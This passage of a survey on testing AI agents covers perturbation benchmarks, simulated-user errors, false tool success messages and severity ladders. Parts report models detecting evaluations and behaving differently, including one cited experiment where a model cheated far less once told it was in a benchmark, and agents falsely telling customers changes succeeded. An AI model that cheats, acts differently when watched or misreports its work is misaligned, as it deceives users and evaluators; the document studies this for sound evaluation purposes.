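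Tolerating noise is a different ability. An agent that always carries on without asking questions would do well on redundant text and badly on missing details. An instruction in the agent's software to finish without asking would have the same effect, regardless of the model's ability. The big drop on Toolathlon may therefore show mainly that these agents rarely ask questions.

In other cases where a detail is missing, the agent can find it itself. For example, Xu and colleagues deleted a trading multiple from the agent's notes but left it in a slide deck. A tester should report these cases separately from those in which only the user knows the answer.

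### MIRAGE and the run with no guide

Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, keep the right answer fixed by never editing the goal. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, gives the agent a clear goal and a separate guide to reaching it. They then make the guide incomplete, incorrect or vague, or change the environment so a correct guide no longer fits, for example by closing a road. Programs check that the task still has a solution after such a change. The tasks include finding a place on a village map, cooking, playing a dungeon game, and 450 tasks on websites.

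Fu and colleagues also ran most of these tasks with no guide at all. This helps because a flawed guide can lower the score in two ways: the agent loses the help of a good guide, and the errors may actively mislead it. These are the navigation results with an incorrect guide:

| Who navigated | Correct guide | Incorrect guide | No guide | Paired drop (points) | Incorrect guide compared with none |
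|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 44% | 24 | +28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 72% | 30% | 13 | +42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 19% | 32% | 44 | −13 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 58% | 24% | 10% | 34 | +14 |
| Llama-3 70B | 38% | 12% | 1% | 26 | +11 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 58% | 31% | 32% | 27 | −1 |

GPT-4o mini lost 44 points with the incorrect guide. It would have lost 31 with no guide, so the errors account for the other 13. With 100 tasks per condition, a difference of 13 points is close to what chance could produce. GPT-4.1 mini still did far better with an incorrect guide than with none.

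The paired drop measures how much performance is lost when a correct guide becomes incorrect. The comparison with no guide shows whether a developer should remove a guide that may be wrong. Qwen-3 14B has a larger paired drop than Qwen-3 235B, but it would also lose more if the developer removed the incorrect guide.

The no-guide run is less helpful when the environment has changed, since a closed road may make the route harder to find with or without a guide. Fu and colleagues report only one no-guide score for navigation. To separate the effect of a misleading guide from the effect of a harder map, a tester would also need to run the changed map with no guide.

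Fu and colleagues tested whether agents failed because they didn't suspect the guide. They warned an agent that its guide might be flawed and showed it an example of recovery. When stored ingredients went missing in the cooking tasks, the warning raised success from 48% to 60%. When the navigation guide gave wrong distances, success went from 22% to 16%, so a lack of suspicion was probably not the main problem there. The agent could see only the nine squares around it, and it could know that a distance was wrong without knowing the right one. With a correct cooking guide, the warning lowered success from 65% to 58%, as the agent began to doubt good instructions.

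Fu and colleagues conclude that people, unlike agents, are generally robust to flawed guides. The navigation results support this less clearly, since people lost 24 points and GPT-4.1 mini lost 13. Only five people took part, and they attempted some of the tasks, not all. The models tested are also well behind current ones, so comparing runs with and without a guide is more useful today than the scores.

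### Goal shifts in AgentChangeBench

A change of goal is meant to change the task's correct answer. To isolate the effect of changing the goal, the tester needs a clean run with the same correct answer as the changed task.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks for banks, airlines and shops, built partly from τ²-Bench. Each task has an ordered list of goals, such as proving one's identity, reviewing transactions and disputing a charge. A language model plays the customer and moves to the next goal after four messages on the current one, after a helpful answer, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

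Most of these shifts are additional requests. A customer who reviews her transactions and then disputes one has not withdrawn her first request, so the agent has no old goal to give up. In the one full conversation that Rana and colleagues print, the customer even states both goals in the first message.

Rana and colleagues count a shift as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent doesn't achieve the goal. For the three main models they tested, whether a shift counts as recovered depends almost entirely on whether the agent transferred the customer. They publish recovery and transfer rates for 14 combinations of these models and the task sets, and in each one the two rates add up to at least 96%. A low recovery rate for one of these models therefore means that it often transferred customers.

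Transferring a customer to a human can be the right decision. In the printed conversation, the bank's dispute tool returned an error, and the customer then asked about limits on wire transfers. The agent had no tool for looking up those limits, so it passed her to a human. A rule that counts every handoff to a human as a failure to recover would penalise that decision.

A higher recovery rate also doesn't imply a higher task score. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task score, 69.9% against 59.5%. Rana and colleagues also give a figure of 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but readers should disregard it because they say in their appendix that they lacked the credits to assess its recovery on these tasks.

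The larger problem is that Rana and colleagues report no paired runs without the shift, though they define a measure for comparing runs with and without it. The task scores could be low because of the shifts, the length of the conversation, or the difficulty of the requests. The agent also affects how many shifts it meets, because the customer moves on after a helpful answer. On the same new retail tasks, they counted 50 shifts for GPT-4o and 134 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

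### Superseded requests in IntentFlux

IntentFlux, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), takes a task that already has a grader, such as a programming exercise or a database query, and splits it into small requirements. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements during a dialogue until only the original task is left. In the clean run, the agent gets that task in a single message, so both runs have the same right answer.

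For the airline, the clean message might be "Move my flight to Friday." In the dialogue, the customer might first ask for Thursday and a hotel, then change the day to Friday and drop the hotel. Zhang and colleagues keep a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, so an agent that still books the hotel fails.

All eight models tested did much worse in the dialogues. They fully solved 58% to 64% of the 125 test tasks from a single message, but 18% to 26% in the dialogues with the most changes.

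In a separate experiment with 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as superseded information accumulated. Both scores come from dialogues with changes, so neither is a clean baseline. The average number of replaced values rose from 0.95 to 2.24, and that of withdrawn requirements from 0.61 to 2.50. The dialogues also grew from 13 turns to 37, so length alone might have lowered the score.

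Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with one model, Qwen3.5-122B. They stated the final task in the first message, then added neutral messages to match the number of turns in the dialogue with changes.

| Tasks | Single message | Equally long, no change | Changing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |
| Short programs (10) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Database queries (21) | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
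| Function calls (21) | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| School mathematics (21) | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Overall, length accounts for 0.044 of the 0.309 loss. In mathematics it accounts for the whole loss, because the model solved 20 of the 21 problems from a single message and 14 in either kind of long dialogue. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to the model committing to an answer too early. Without the control, a tester would have wrongly blamed the changes. The size of the overall gap is uncertain, since the same model scored 0.367 on dialogues with changes in another of their experiments.

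In that other experiment, the model also received an exact list of the final requirements at the end of the dialogue. Its score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, well below the 0.778 it reached from a single message. Less than half of the loss therefore came from failing to work out what the user finally wanted. Old plans and conclusions in the dialogue may have kept influencing the answer. In the function-calling tasks, a common mistake was to accept the new value but put it in the wrong field.

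In 100 tasks where the agent used live tools, a reminder did remove the loss. The same model scored 0.697 with no changes and 0.594 with them, but 0.720 when the simulated user restated the final request before closing. A simulated user that sums up what it wants can therefore remove the effect the test is meant to measure.

### The control that is still missing

The two designs rule out different explanations for a low score:

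| Possible explanation | AgentChangeBench | IntentFlux |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue is longer | Not ruled out | Tested with one model |
| The user makes more requests | Not ruled out, since each shift adds one | The final task is the same, but the user sends more instructions on the way |
| The final task is harder | Not ruled out | Ruled out, since both runs share a final task and grader |
| The simulated user behaves differently | Not ruled out, since its messages depend on the agent | Reduced by scheduling the changes in advance |

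Both designs lack a dialogue in which the user reveals the task gradually but never changes her mind. IntentFlux's long control gives the agent the whole task at the start, while in its changing dialogues the user gives the details gradually and revises some of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that models lose track of tasks when the details arrive gradually, so part of the remaining loss may come from the gradual delivery rather than the revisions.

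For the airline agent, a full comparison would need four versions of the same final request:

1. The customer asks in one message to move a particular booking to Friday.
2. She sends the same message, followed by neutral messages.
3. She asks to move a flight, later says which booking, and later still says Friday.
4. She does the same, but says Thursday before she says Friday.

Versions 3 and 4 should have the same number of turns, with a neutral message in version 3 at the point where the customer says Thursday in version 4. The difference between their scores would then be the best estimate of the effect of changing the goal.

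Timing also matters when agents act during the conversation. Most IntentFlux tasks ask for an answer only at the end, but an airline agent may already have cancelled the flight when the customer decides to keep it. A slower agent that is still looking up the booking would pass the same test. The tester can avoid this by having the customer change her mind at a fixed point in the task, such as just before the agent first tries to modify the database.

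### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Suppose the tester instructs the simulated customer to switch to a Friday flight halfway through, but the model playing the customer never asks for the change and thanks the agent for cancelling. The agent has done everything the customer asked, but the grader records a failure to adapt because the booking was cancelled instead of changed to a Friday flight. In IntentFlux, a simulated user's mistakes would lower only the intervention scores, because the single-message runs don't need a conversation.

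Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of their simulated user's messages and found that 96% carried out the scheduled change faithfully. At that rate, about a third of dialogues with ten such messages would contain at least one error. Most errors were needless repetition, and an audit recovered the intended final task in 95% of test cases. Errors this rare can't explain a loss of 30 points, but they could affect a difference of a few points between agents.

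Automatic checks miss many of these mistakes. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and designs, and had a language model replay the user with a new agent. They then gave the simulated user ten deliberate faults, one at a time, and tested whether existing quality measures scored the faulty replays lower. Several of the faults could pass for a failure of the agent:

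| What the simulated user does | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|
| Pursues a different goal | The agent ignored the goal |
| Drops some of the requirements | The agent forgot them |
| Ends the session early | The agent was too slow to recover |
| Stays critical after the agent meets every requirement | The agent did poor work |

Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent. Zhou and colleagues' own measures detected all ten, but they designed these measures after seeing the others fail, so faults they hadn't planned for would be a harder test.

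Simulated users also make such mistakes without any sabotage. In one session, a real user repeatedly asked for a payment card image in 8K resolution, and the simulated user was instructed to require this too. During the replay, the simulated user dropped the requirement and approved an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels. A grader that still required 8K would fail the agent for delivering what its user had accepted. An agent could also pass without delivering what its user wanted. Another simulated user wanted a logo and a banner, and said "perfect" both to an agent that made the image files and to one that only wrote prompts for making them.

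Detecting a fault on average across runs is also much easier than finding the runs it spoiled. Zhou and colleagues pooled five faults that affect individual replays and used their best measure to filter out the faulty replays. When they set the filter to let through 10% of these, it kept only 17% of the sound ones.

The choice of simulator can change which agent looks better. Zhou and colleagues compared how nine agents ranked based on real users' reactions with how they ranked based on the reactions of each of six simulators. The best simulator ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way real users did, and another matched them on about 26. The sessions involved creative and technical work, so agreement could differ in customer service.

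For a goal-change test, the simplest precaution is to have a program send the goal-change message in fixed words. The tester should also check that the customer's messages, taken together, ask for the final task that the grader expects. If they don't, the tester should rerun the case whether the agent passed or failed, because rerunning only the failures would inflate the score.

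## Trace evidence that the agent met the fault and could have detected it

Suppose the airline customer asks for a later flight. The agent calls the tool that changes reservations and the tool returns "success", but the tester has blocked the change. The agent then tells the customer that her flight has changed. In one run, the agent looked up the reservation after the call, before replying to her, and received a record that still listed the old flight. In another, it never looked. Both runs contain the same false statement and get the same score, but the agent had evidence that the statement was false only in the first run.

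*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of runs like this to show that delivering a fault isn't enough to establish what the test measures. The tester chooses the fault, but what the agent sees next depends on its own tool calls. To claim that an agent believed a false message despite contrary evidence, the tester has to check each trace for that evidence.

### What counts as counterevidence

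*Counterevidence* is an observation available to the agent that is sufficient to refute an injected falsehood. He and colleagues set five conditions for it:

| Condition | Requirement | Something that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the one that carried the falsehood | The customer's guess about what the airline did |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | The record of her other booking |
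| Scope | It concerns the state or request that the falsehood is about | A lookup from before the agent tried to change the flight |
| Independence | The tester hasn't altered it to match the falsehood | A lookup that the tester has also faked |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent knows about the task and tools, it contradicts the falsehood | A price that differs from the catalogue, when nothing requires the two to match |

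Sufficiency is the condition testers are most likely to overlook. One of the four kinds of fault in SSCBench changes the recorded option of an item in a shop order, such as its colour. The shop's product record lists every valid variant, but the agent can use it to rule out the false option only after also seeing which variant belongs to this order. A tester who counted every relevant lookup as counterevidence would credit the agent with knowledge it didn't yet have.

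### When the evidence arrives

He and colleagues mark four moments in each trace:

- T_F: the fault reaches the agent.
- T_E: the agent has received everything needed to refute the falsehood.
- T_S: the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or action, correctly or not.
- T_U: the agent first treats the falsehood as true.

They then compare T_E with T_S, which is defined even in runs where the agent never accepts the falsehood. Counterevidence is early if it arrives before T_S (T_E < T_S), late if it arrives after T_S, and absent if it never arrives (T_E = ∞).

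A case enters the benchmark only if the agent could have found the counterevidence in time. Formally, at least one legal continuation after the fault must satisfy

T_E < T_S < ∞

The designers have to record such a continuation. They must leave the fault in place, keep the agent's normal permissions, and use no information that the agent couldn't have obtained itself. In the flight example, they could look up the reservation by its number and then reply to the customer. BreakingWeb's detectability rule requires only that a change be visible somewhere, whereas this recording also shows how the agent could reach it. The continuation doesn't have to complete the task, though, so a case can pass even if the agent can't fix the problem it finds.

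The fault also has to reach the agent, as it did in 1,189 of SSCBench's 1,191 intervention runs. When faults strike at random, comparing the runs that met one with the runs that didn't can overstate the harm, because an agent that is struggling makes more calls and so meets more faults. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) show this in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, using agents that solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that gives a wrong answer 15% of the time. For one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, this comparison gave an estimated accuracy loss of 26 points. Comparing runs by whether the first call was faulty, which the agent can't influence, gave 8.4 points.

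### False success messages in 141 runs

SSCBench has 30 cases for each of its four kinds of fault, set in the shop and airline tasks of the original tau-bench. He et al. tested five agents, and ran a case with the fault only if the agent had first solved the task without it. The main analysis included 141 runs with the false success message. The agent adopted the falsehood in 101 of them, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through.

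The published shares for each agent make it possible to work out how many runs fell into each group:

| Counterevidence | Runs | Adopted the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only after first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| All | 141 | 101 (72%) |

Only 17 of the 101 adoptions support the claim that an agent relied on the message despite evidence against it. In the other 84, the agent had no evidence contradicting the tool when it first used the message. The 72% figure is accurate for how often the falsehood spread, but it overstates how often agents disregarded evidence.

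The agents also differed greatly in what they saw:

| Agent's model | Runs | Before first use | Only after | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Luna adopted the falsehood once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw a contradiction, so these runs can't show whether it would ignore one. The same agent can also see different evidence when it repeats the same case. Across all kinds of fault, the timing category changed between runs in 11 of the 89 combinations of agent and case with usable repeats.

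The agent's final belief doesn't show whether it made an error earlier. By the end, the agent no longer endorsed the falsehood in 26 of the 27 late runs, but it still did in 14 of the 17 early adoptions. A tester who read only the last message would count most of the late runs as recoveries, although the agent had already misinformed the customer. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief, and repairing the damage.

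An agent can also have the evidence in its context without noticing it. Another kind of fault moves the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicts with the outbound flight in the same tool response. The conflicting evidence appeared early in all 149 runs, and the agents always adopted the false date. These runs support the stronger claim much better than the false success messages do, but they don't show whether the agents missed the conflict or saw it and carried on.

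### Removing the cue to look

He and colleagues also ran 115 matched pairs of false-success cases with four of the agents, with and without a cue to read the reservation again:

| Measure | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reservation again | 61 | 18 |
| Saw counterevidence before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Adopted the falsehood | 76 | 115 |

Adoption rose from 66% to 100%, although the fault was the same in both conditions. Neither rate measures the agent's general ability to verify information, because without the cue the test produced no runs in which an agent had to weigh the tool's message against the record, and with the cue the result depends partly on how well the agent responds to cues.

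Another check kept the lookups but made the record agree with the false message. Agents then adopted the falsehood in all 56 pairs, up from 47. The agents that had avoided it were therefore reacting to the contradiction, not just distrusting the tool. He and colleagues caution that the cue check doesn't prove that earlier evidence caused the lower adoption, since a cue might also make an agent more careful in other ways.

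### Is failing to look the failure?

One could reply that none of this excuses DeepSeek V4 Pro. It told customers that their flights had changed without first checking whether they had, and a verification test is meant to measure whether an agent checks.

That is a fair reading if the target property is checking before acting. It doesn't support a claim about how the agent handles contradictory evidence. Because no run avoided the falsehood without early counterevidence, the two abilities separate neatly:

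share that avoided the falsehood = share that saw counterevidence in time × share of those that heeded it

40/141 = 57/141 × 40/57

28% ≈ 40% × 70%

Most of the loss comes from the first factor. A developer could address it by having the software read back every change automatically, but that wouldn't help agents that saw the record and ignored it. The first factor also doesn't measure only deliberate checking, because an agent may look up the reservation to quote a price and find the contradiction by accident.

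Whether an agent was wrong not to check also depends on whether it had a reason to check. According to the tool description in SSCBench, a success message means the change has gone through, which gives the agent less reason to check. BreakingWeb's forged success messages are a clearer test of checking, because its shared instructions required every agent to verify its work before finishing. A visible fault also gives the agent a reason to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 59% when it returned a believable wrong value.

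How often a model checks a tool's results on one task also doesn't predict how often it will check them on another. Three of the models that Adeniji and colleagues tested re-ran between 41% and 70% of the calculator's faulty results on school arithmetic, but none on chemistry problems with the same calculator. The models could probably tell that a small sum was wrong, but not that a molecular energy was. The numbers and the size of the errors also differed between the tasks, so it is clearer that the models checked less on chemistry than how much less the change of subject made them check.

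### Facts that change during the task

The same difficulty arises when the agent reads something true that later becomes false. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes such tests for agents that use workplace software. In one, the agent books a clinic appointment whose location changes after the agent has seen it. In another, the reimbursement limit changes before the agent approves an insurance claim.

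Kadu and colleagues set requirements on timing, scope and delivery. The application must first show the agent the old value, then make the change exactly once, at the agent's next relevant request. If the change came earlier, the agent would have no outdated value to rely on. The change must affect only the intended record. The logs must show separately that the application sent a page and that the model received it, though they note that neither event proves the agent understood the page.

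The original source stayed open to the agent throughout, and only the information on the final review screen varied:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | Not tested | 10/10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | Not tested | 9/10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0/10 | Not tested | 5/10 |

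Opus 5 could clearly book the right appointment once it saw the new location, but it rarely went back to look. It followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder. Its 0/16 result therefore doesn't show that it handles updated facts badly. On the insurance task, it requested the policy again in all ten runs without a prompt. The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, and the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. That may explain the difference, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Kadu and colleagues don't treat a failure to re-check as a breach of the instructions, which seems right for the clinic, where nobody had told the agent that locations might change.

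The experiments also included a placebo control, which changed an irrelevant record at the same point in the task. Opus 5 passed all three of these controls in the clinic, and Sonnet 5 passed all three on insurance. These results show that the test machinery doesn't always break the task, but each is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 37%. The controls also displayed the extra information on the review screen. The clinic experiment had no matching control without that information, so we don't know how often Opus 5 would have booked correctly without it if nothing relevant had changed.

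These checks can catch serious mistakes. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own system during development, seven of them after they had already scored an agent's run with the faulty code. When another AI agent designed 39 corrupted run records, the finished system caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean, though Kadu and colleagues dispute some of the expected verdicts.

### Can people and programs read the traces?

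All of this depends on labelling the traces correctly. In SSCBench, three reviewers independently labelled 120 runs without knowing which model had produced them. Their agreement, measured with a kappa for more than two raters, was 0.97 for adoption and 0.99 for whether counterevidence came early, late or never. All three identified a first use in 115 runs, and they chose the same step in 114 of them.

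Agreement is much lower when the question is vaguer. Adeniji et al. asked two people whether an agent had genuinely verified a result, and the kappa between them was 0.29. He et al. gave their reviewers a written description of each falsehood and what would refute it, which probably explains much of the gap, though the traces also differed.

Simple programs can also misjudge whether an agent verified a result. Adeniji and colleagues used one that looked for a repeated calculation. It credited agents that were stuck in a loop and missed agents that silently corrected the calculator. Claude Opus 4.8 used the wrong value in only 9% of the cases where the trace showed whether it had done so. In 57%, it substituted another value without re-running the calculation or commenting on the error. SSCBench's definition of counterevidence would miss these corrections as well, because it counts only information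 that the agent receives, not what the agent can work out for itself.

He and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the human reviewers. Given the trace, the tool descriptions and the policy, the model found 56% of the cases where the agent adopted the falsehood. When also given the falsehood and what would refute it, the model found 83%. But with this extra information, it also reported adoption in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had met the fault without adopting it, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. The model seems to have detected the fault more than the agent's reliance on it. It also found the exact step where the agent first relied on the falsehood in only 49% of cases.

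A second automatic method found 93% of adoptions when counterevidence arrived early but only 9% when it never arrived. A tester using this method would miss almost every failure by an agent that never looks for counterevidence, so that agent would appear robust.

Giving a judge the full trace isn't enough either. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), two such judges flagged clean controls more often than runs with silent write failures, the same kind of fault as the false success message. They scored −0.10 and −0.20, while a verifier that searched the trace with queries scored 1.00. Automatic labelling can work, but testers should compare its labels with human labels separately for traces where counterevidence appears early, late or not at all.

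### When the agent recognises the test

The agent may also work out that it is in a test. OpenAI reports that stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many interventions consist of these things, so the intervention run may be easier to recognise as a test than the clean run. The paired drop would then include the effect of that recognition.

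How often models mention being tested varies widely. Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real use of OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. In contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), which used questions from an honesty benchmark, found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six open models.

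A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations with moderate accuracy using the internal activity of all six models they studied. However, that signal barely predicted which answers mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. Counting such mentions in traces will therefore miss some cases of recognition, perhaps most.

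The effect on behaviour depends on the model and on the purpose it attributes to the test. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study scored 10.2 to 37.4 points lower in the test than in real use. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and a case whose purpose a model identifies correctly may also be easier for it.

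Other evidence points to effects of very different sizes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the SSCBench agents, reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier ones, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. But a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model. After one line was added describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

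If the airline agent recognizes that it is being tested, its score could rise or fall depending on what it guesses the test is for. It may take the old refund policy for a planted attack, ignore it, and pass without comparing any dates. Or it may decide that the test is about following documents, pay the full refund, and fail.

A tester can measure part of this by repeating both the clean and the intervention runs with an added line saying the task is a test. If the drop from the clean to the intervention runs changes a lot, the drop depends on what the agent believes about its situation. If it doesn't change, the agent may be indifferent to being tested, or it may have already recognised the test without the line.

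## Severity levels and controlled difficulty

A trace can show that the airline agent hit a timeout and could have checked whether the refund had gone through, but not how the agent would have coped with two or five timeouts in a row. To find out, a tester builds a *severity ladder*, a series of variants of one task that differ only in the strength of the intervention.

A ladder of severity levels lets the tester check two predictions that should hold if the family tests what its label claims. As severity rises, the agent should do worse, and the family's own measure should change more than other measures do. For example, as the refund tool times out more often, the agent should leave more refunds unpaid or pay more of them twice, but it should still ask customers for confirmation as often as before.

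Random variation between runs or a mistake in one variant rarely produces a steady decline over several levels, but a side effect that grows with severity can. Each extra timeout uses up a step and adds text to the context, so if the step limit were tight, even an agent with perfect judgement would do worse at each successive level. The second prediction helps check for this, because an agent that is short of steps or losing track of a long context would probably start skipping confirmations too.

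### Requested severity, measured severity and difficulty

*Requested severity* is the level the designer specifies, for example by prompting a language model to write a "heavily misleading" refund policy. *Measured severity* is the finished variant's score on a fixed measure, such as the number of false statements in the policy. *Difficulty* is how much agents' or people's performance drops when they attempt the variant.

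The three can differ for the same variant. When asked for a heavily misleading policy, the model may write a document with only one false sentence, and that sentence may still fool every agent.

The dose an agent receives also depends on what it does. If a tester schedules three timeouts on the refund tool, an agent that calls the tool once will meet only one. It is best to record both the scheduled and actual numbers of timeouts, and to compare agents by the scheduled number because it doesn't depend on how many calls the agent makes.

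### Seven ladders on school mathematics

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) distinguishes the severity requested for an alteration from the severity measured. The study uses single questions, not agent tasks. It alters 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, each at five severity levels. A language model wrote 5,673 candidate versions, and 4,473 passed automatic checks, such as whether the numbers and the answer were unchanged. If a candidate was requested at level 3 but measured at level 2, the study counted it as level 2.

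For five of the families, the measure is the share of the text that changed:

change = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of characters that match between the original and the altered problem, and T is the combined length of the two. Each family has its own cut-offs for turning this share into a level. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on how forceful the strongest added instruction is, from a mild suggestion (level 1) to a fake administrator's order (level 5).

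Golsefid then finds each model's *collapse point*, the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The model o4-mini solved 98.0% of those, so its collapse point is the first level where it scores below 78.4%.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Spelling errors and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
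| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Padding | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

A collapse point accounts for differences in the models' starting accuracy, but it is sensitive to chance. With about 120 questions in a level, roughly the average here, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Because the collapse point is the first of five levels to fall below the threshold, a chance dip at any of several levels could register as an early collapse. Golsefid reports no confidence intervals.

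A collapse in accuracy at level 1, such as GPT-4o mini's on irrelevant sentences, shows that the model is sensitive to the intervention, but not that increasing the severity does more harm. To check whether it does, a tester would need results from weaker variants or the accuracy at each higher level.

The five levels in the last row are kinds of unanswerable question: missing information, invented evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity, and an impossible premise. Golsefid states that these are categories rather than doses, so their order is a matter of choice. Putting impossible premises first would move the collapse point of three of the models from level 3 to level 1.

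These questions also distort the accuracy that Golsefid reports for all families together. For o4-mini, it falls from 98% on the unaltered problems to 65% at level 5. Golsefid attributes the steep fall at that level to the impossible premises, of which the three larger models recognised only 7% to 8%. o4-mini never collapsed under five of the seven families, so the overall curve does not show that strong interventions in general lower accuracy much more than moderate ones.

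### Why changed characters don't measure difficulty

Golsefid concludes that the level at which a model fails depends on the intervention family. These failure levels do differ, but level 3 of one family is not necessarily as hard as level 3 of another. The cut-off points between levels differ from family to family, and moving them would change which family appears to break a model first.

Using the same cut-off points everywhere wouldn't solve this, as the airline's refund policy shows. Suppose the policy is 2,000 characters long and a tester changes "half the fare" to "full fare". The edit changes well under 1% of the text, but an agent that follows it pays the customer twice what she is owed. If the tester instead adds 2,000 characters about airport lounges, the same formula gives a change of 1 − 4,000/6,000, or 33%, yet a competent agent can ignore all of the added text.

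The mathematics results show the same mismatch. Conflicting instructions changed relatively little of the text, while padding added a lot by design. Golsefid also computes accuracy with extra weight on the questions whose text changed most, and o4-mini scored 87.1% on conflicting instructions and 99.0% on padding. Character counts can sensibly order the variants within one family, such as different amounts of padding, but they can't be used to compare the difficulty of padding with that of conflicting instructions.

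Xu and colleagues found something similar with tool descriptions. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, even though removing a tool sounds more severe. A tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so the agent has no sign that it has misunderstood.

The checks on AgentPerturb's variants may explain part of the difference. The verifier rejects any edit that leaves no way to reach the answer, so a tester can remove only tools that the agent can manage without. A false description can be attached to a tool that the agent needs. To compare the two kinds of edit fairly, a tester would have to apply both to the same tools.

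### Four ladders in AgentCollabBench

Mazumder and colleagues defined three graded levels for each of the four kinds of failure in AgentCollabBench, their benchmark for teams of agents. They tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 50 tasks per level.

| What increases | What they measured | Low | Medium | High | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from other agents | Turns in which the agent breaks its rule | 6.8% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 0.211 (0.055 to 0.359) |
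| Plausibility of a false fact | Responses that treat it as true | 40.1% | 59.5% | 81.1% | 0.411 (0.246 to 0.552) |
| Intensity of the private information planted | Private identifiers that reappear in the next task | 7.2% | 11.0% | 26.1% | 0.146 (−0.023 to 0.308) |
| Separation between agents | How far along the team a marked string travels | 72.7% | 60.5% | 36.0% | −0.313 (−0.455 to −0.141) |

The rank correlation would be 0 if a task's level were unrelated to its score. All four correlations have the expected sign, and the average score on each ladder moves steadily in the expected direction as the level rises. The evidence is strong for false facts and for separation, moderate for pressure, and inconclusive for private information, where the interval includes zero.

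Leaks of private information more than tripled but still gave the weakest correlation. In the benchmark's main runs, at least three-quarters of the tasks had no leak. If most tasks in the ladder also had none, a few large leaks could raise the average a lot while barely affecting the ranks.

Mazumder and colleagues make a further argument from the four signs. If the ladders had no effect, each correlation would be equally likely to come out in either direction, so all four would be right with probability

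(1/2)⁴ = 0.0625

Contrary to their conclusion, this doesn't support the validity of each measure independently. Chance would produce this result one time in 16, which is too often to meet even the usual threshold of one in 20. The calculation also ignores the size of the effects, which is the real evidence. The false-fact correlation alone is much stronger evidence than all four signs together.

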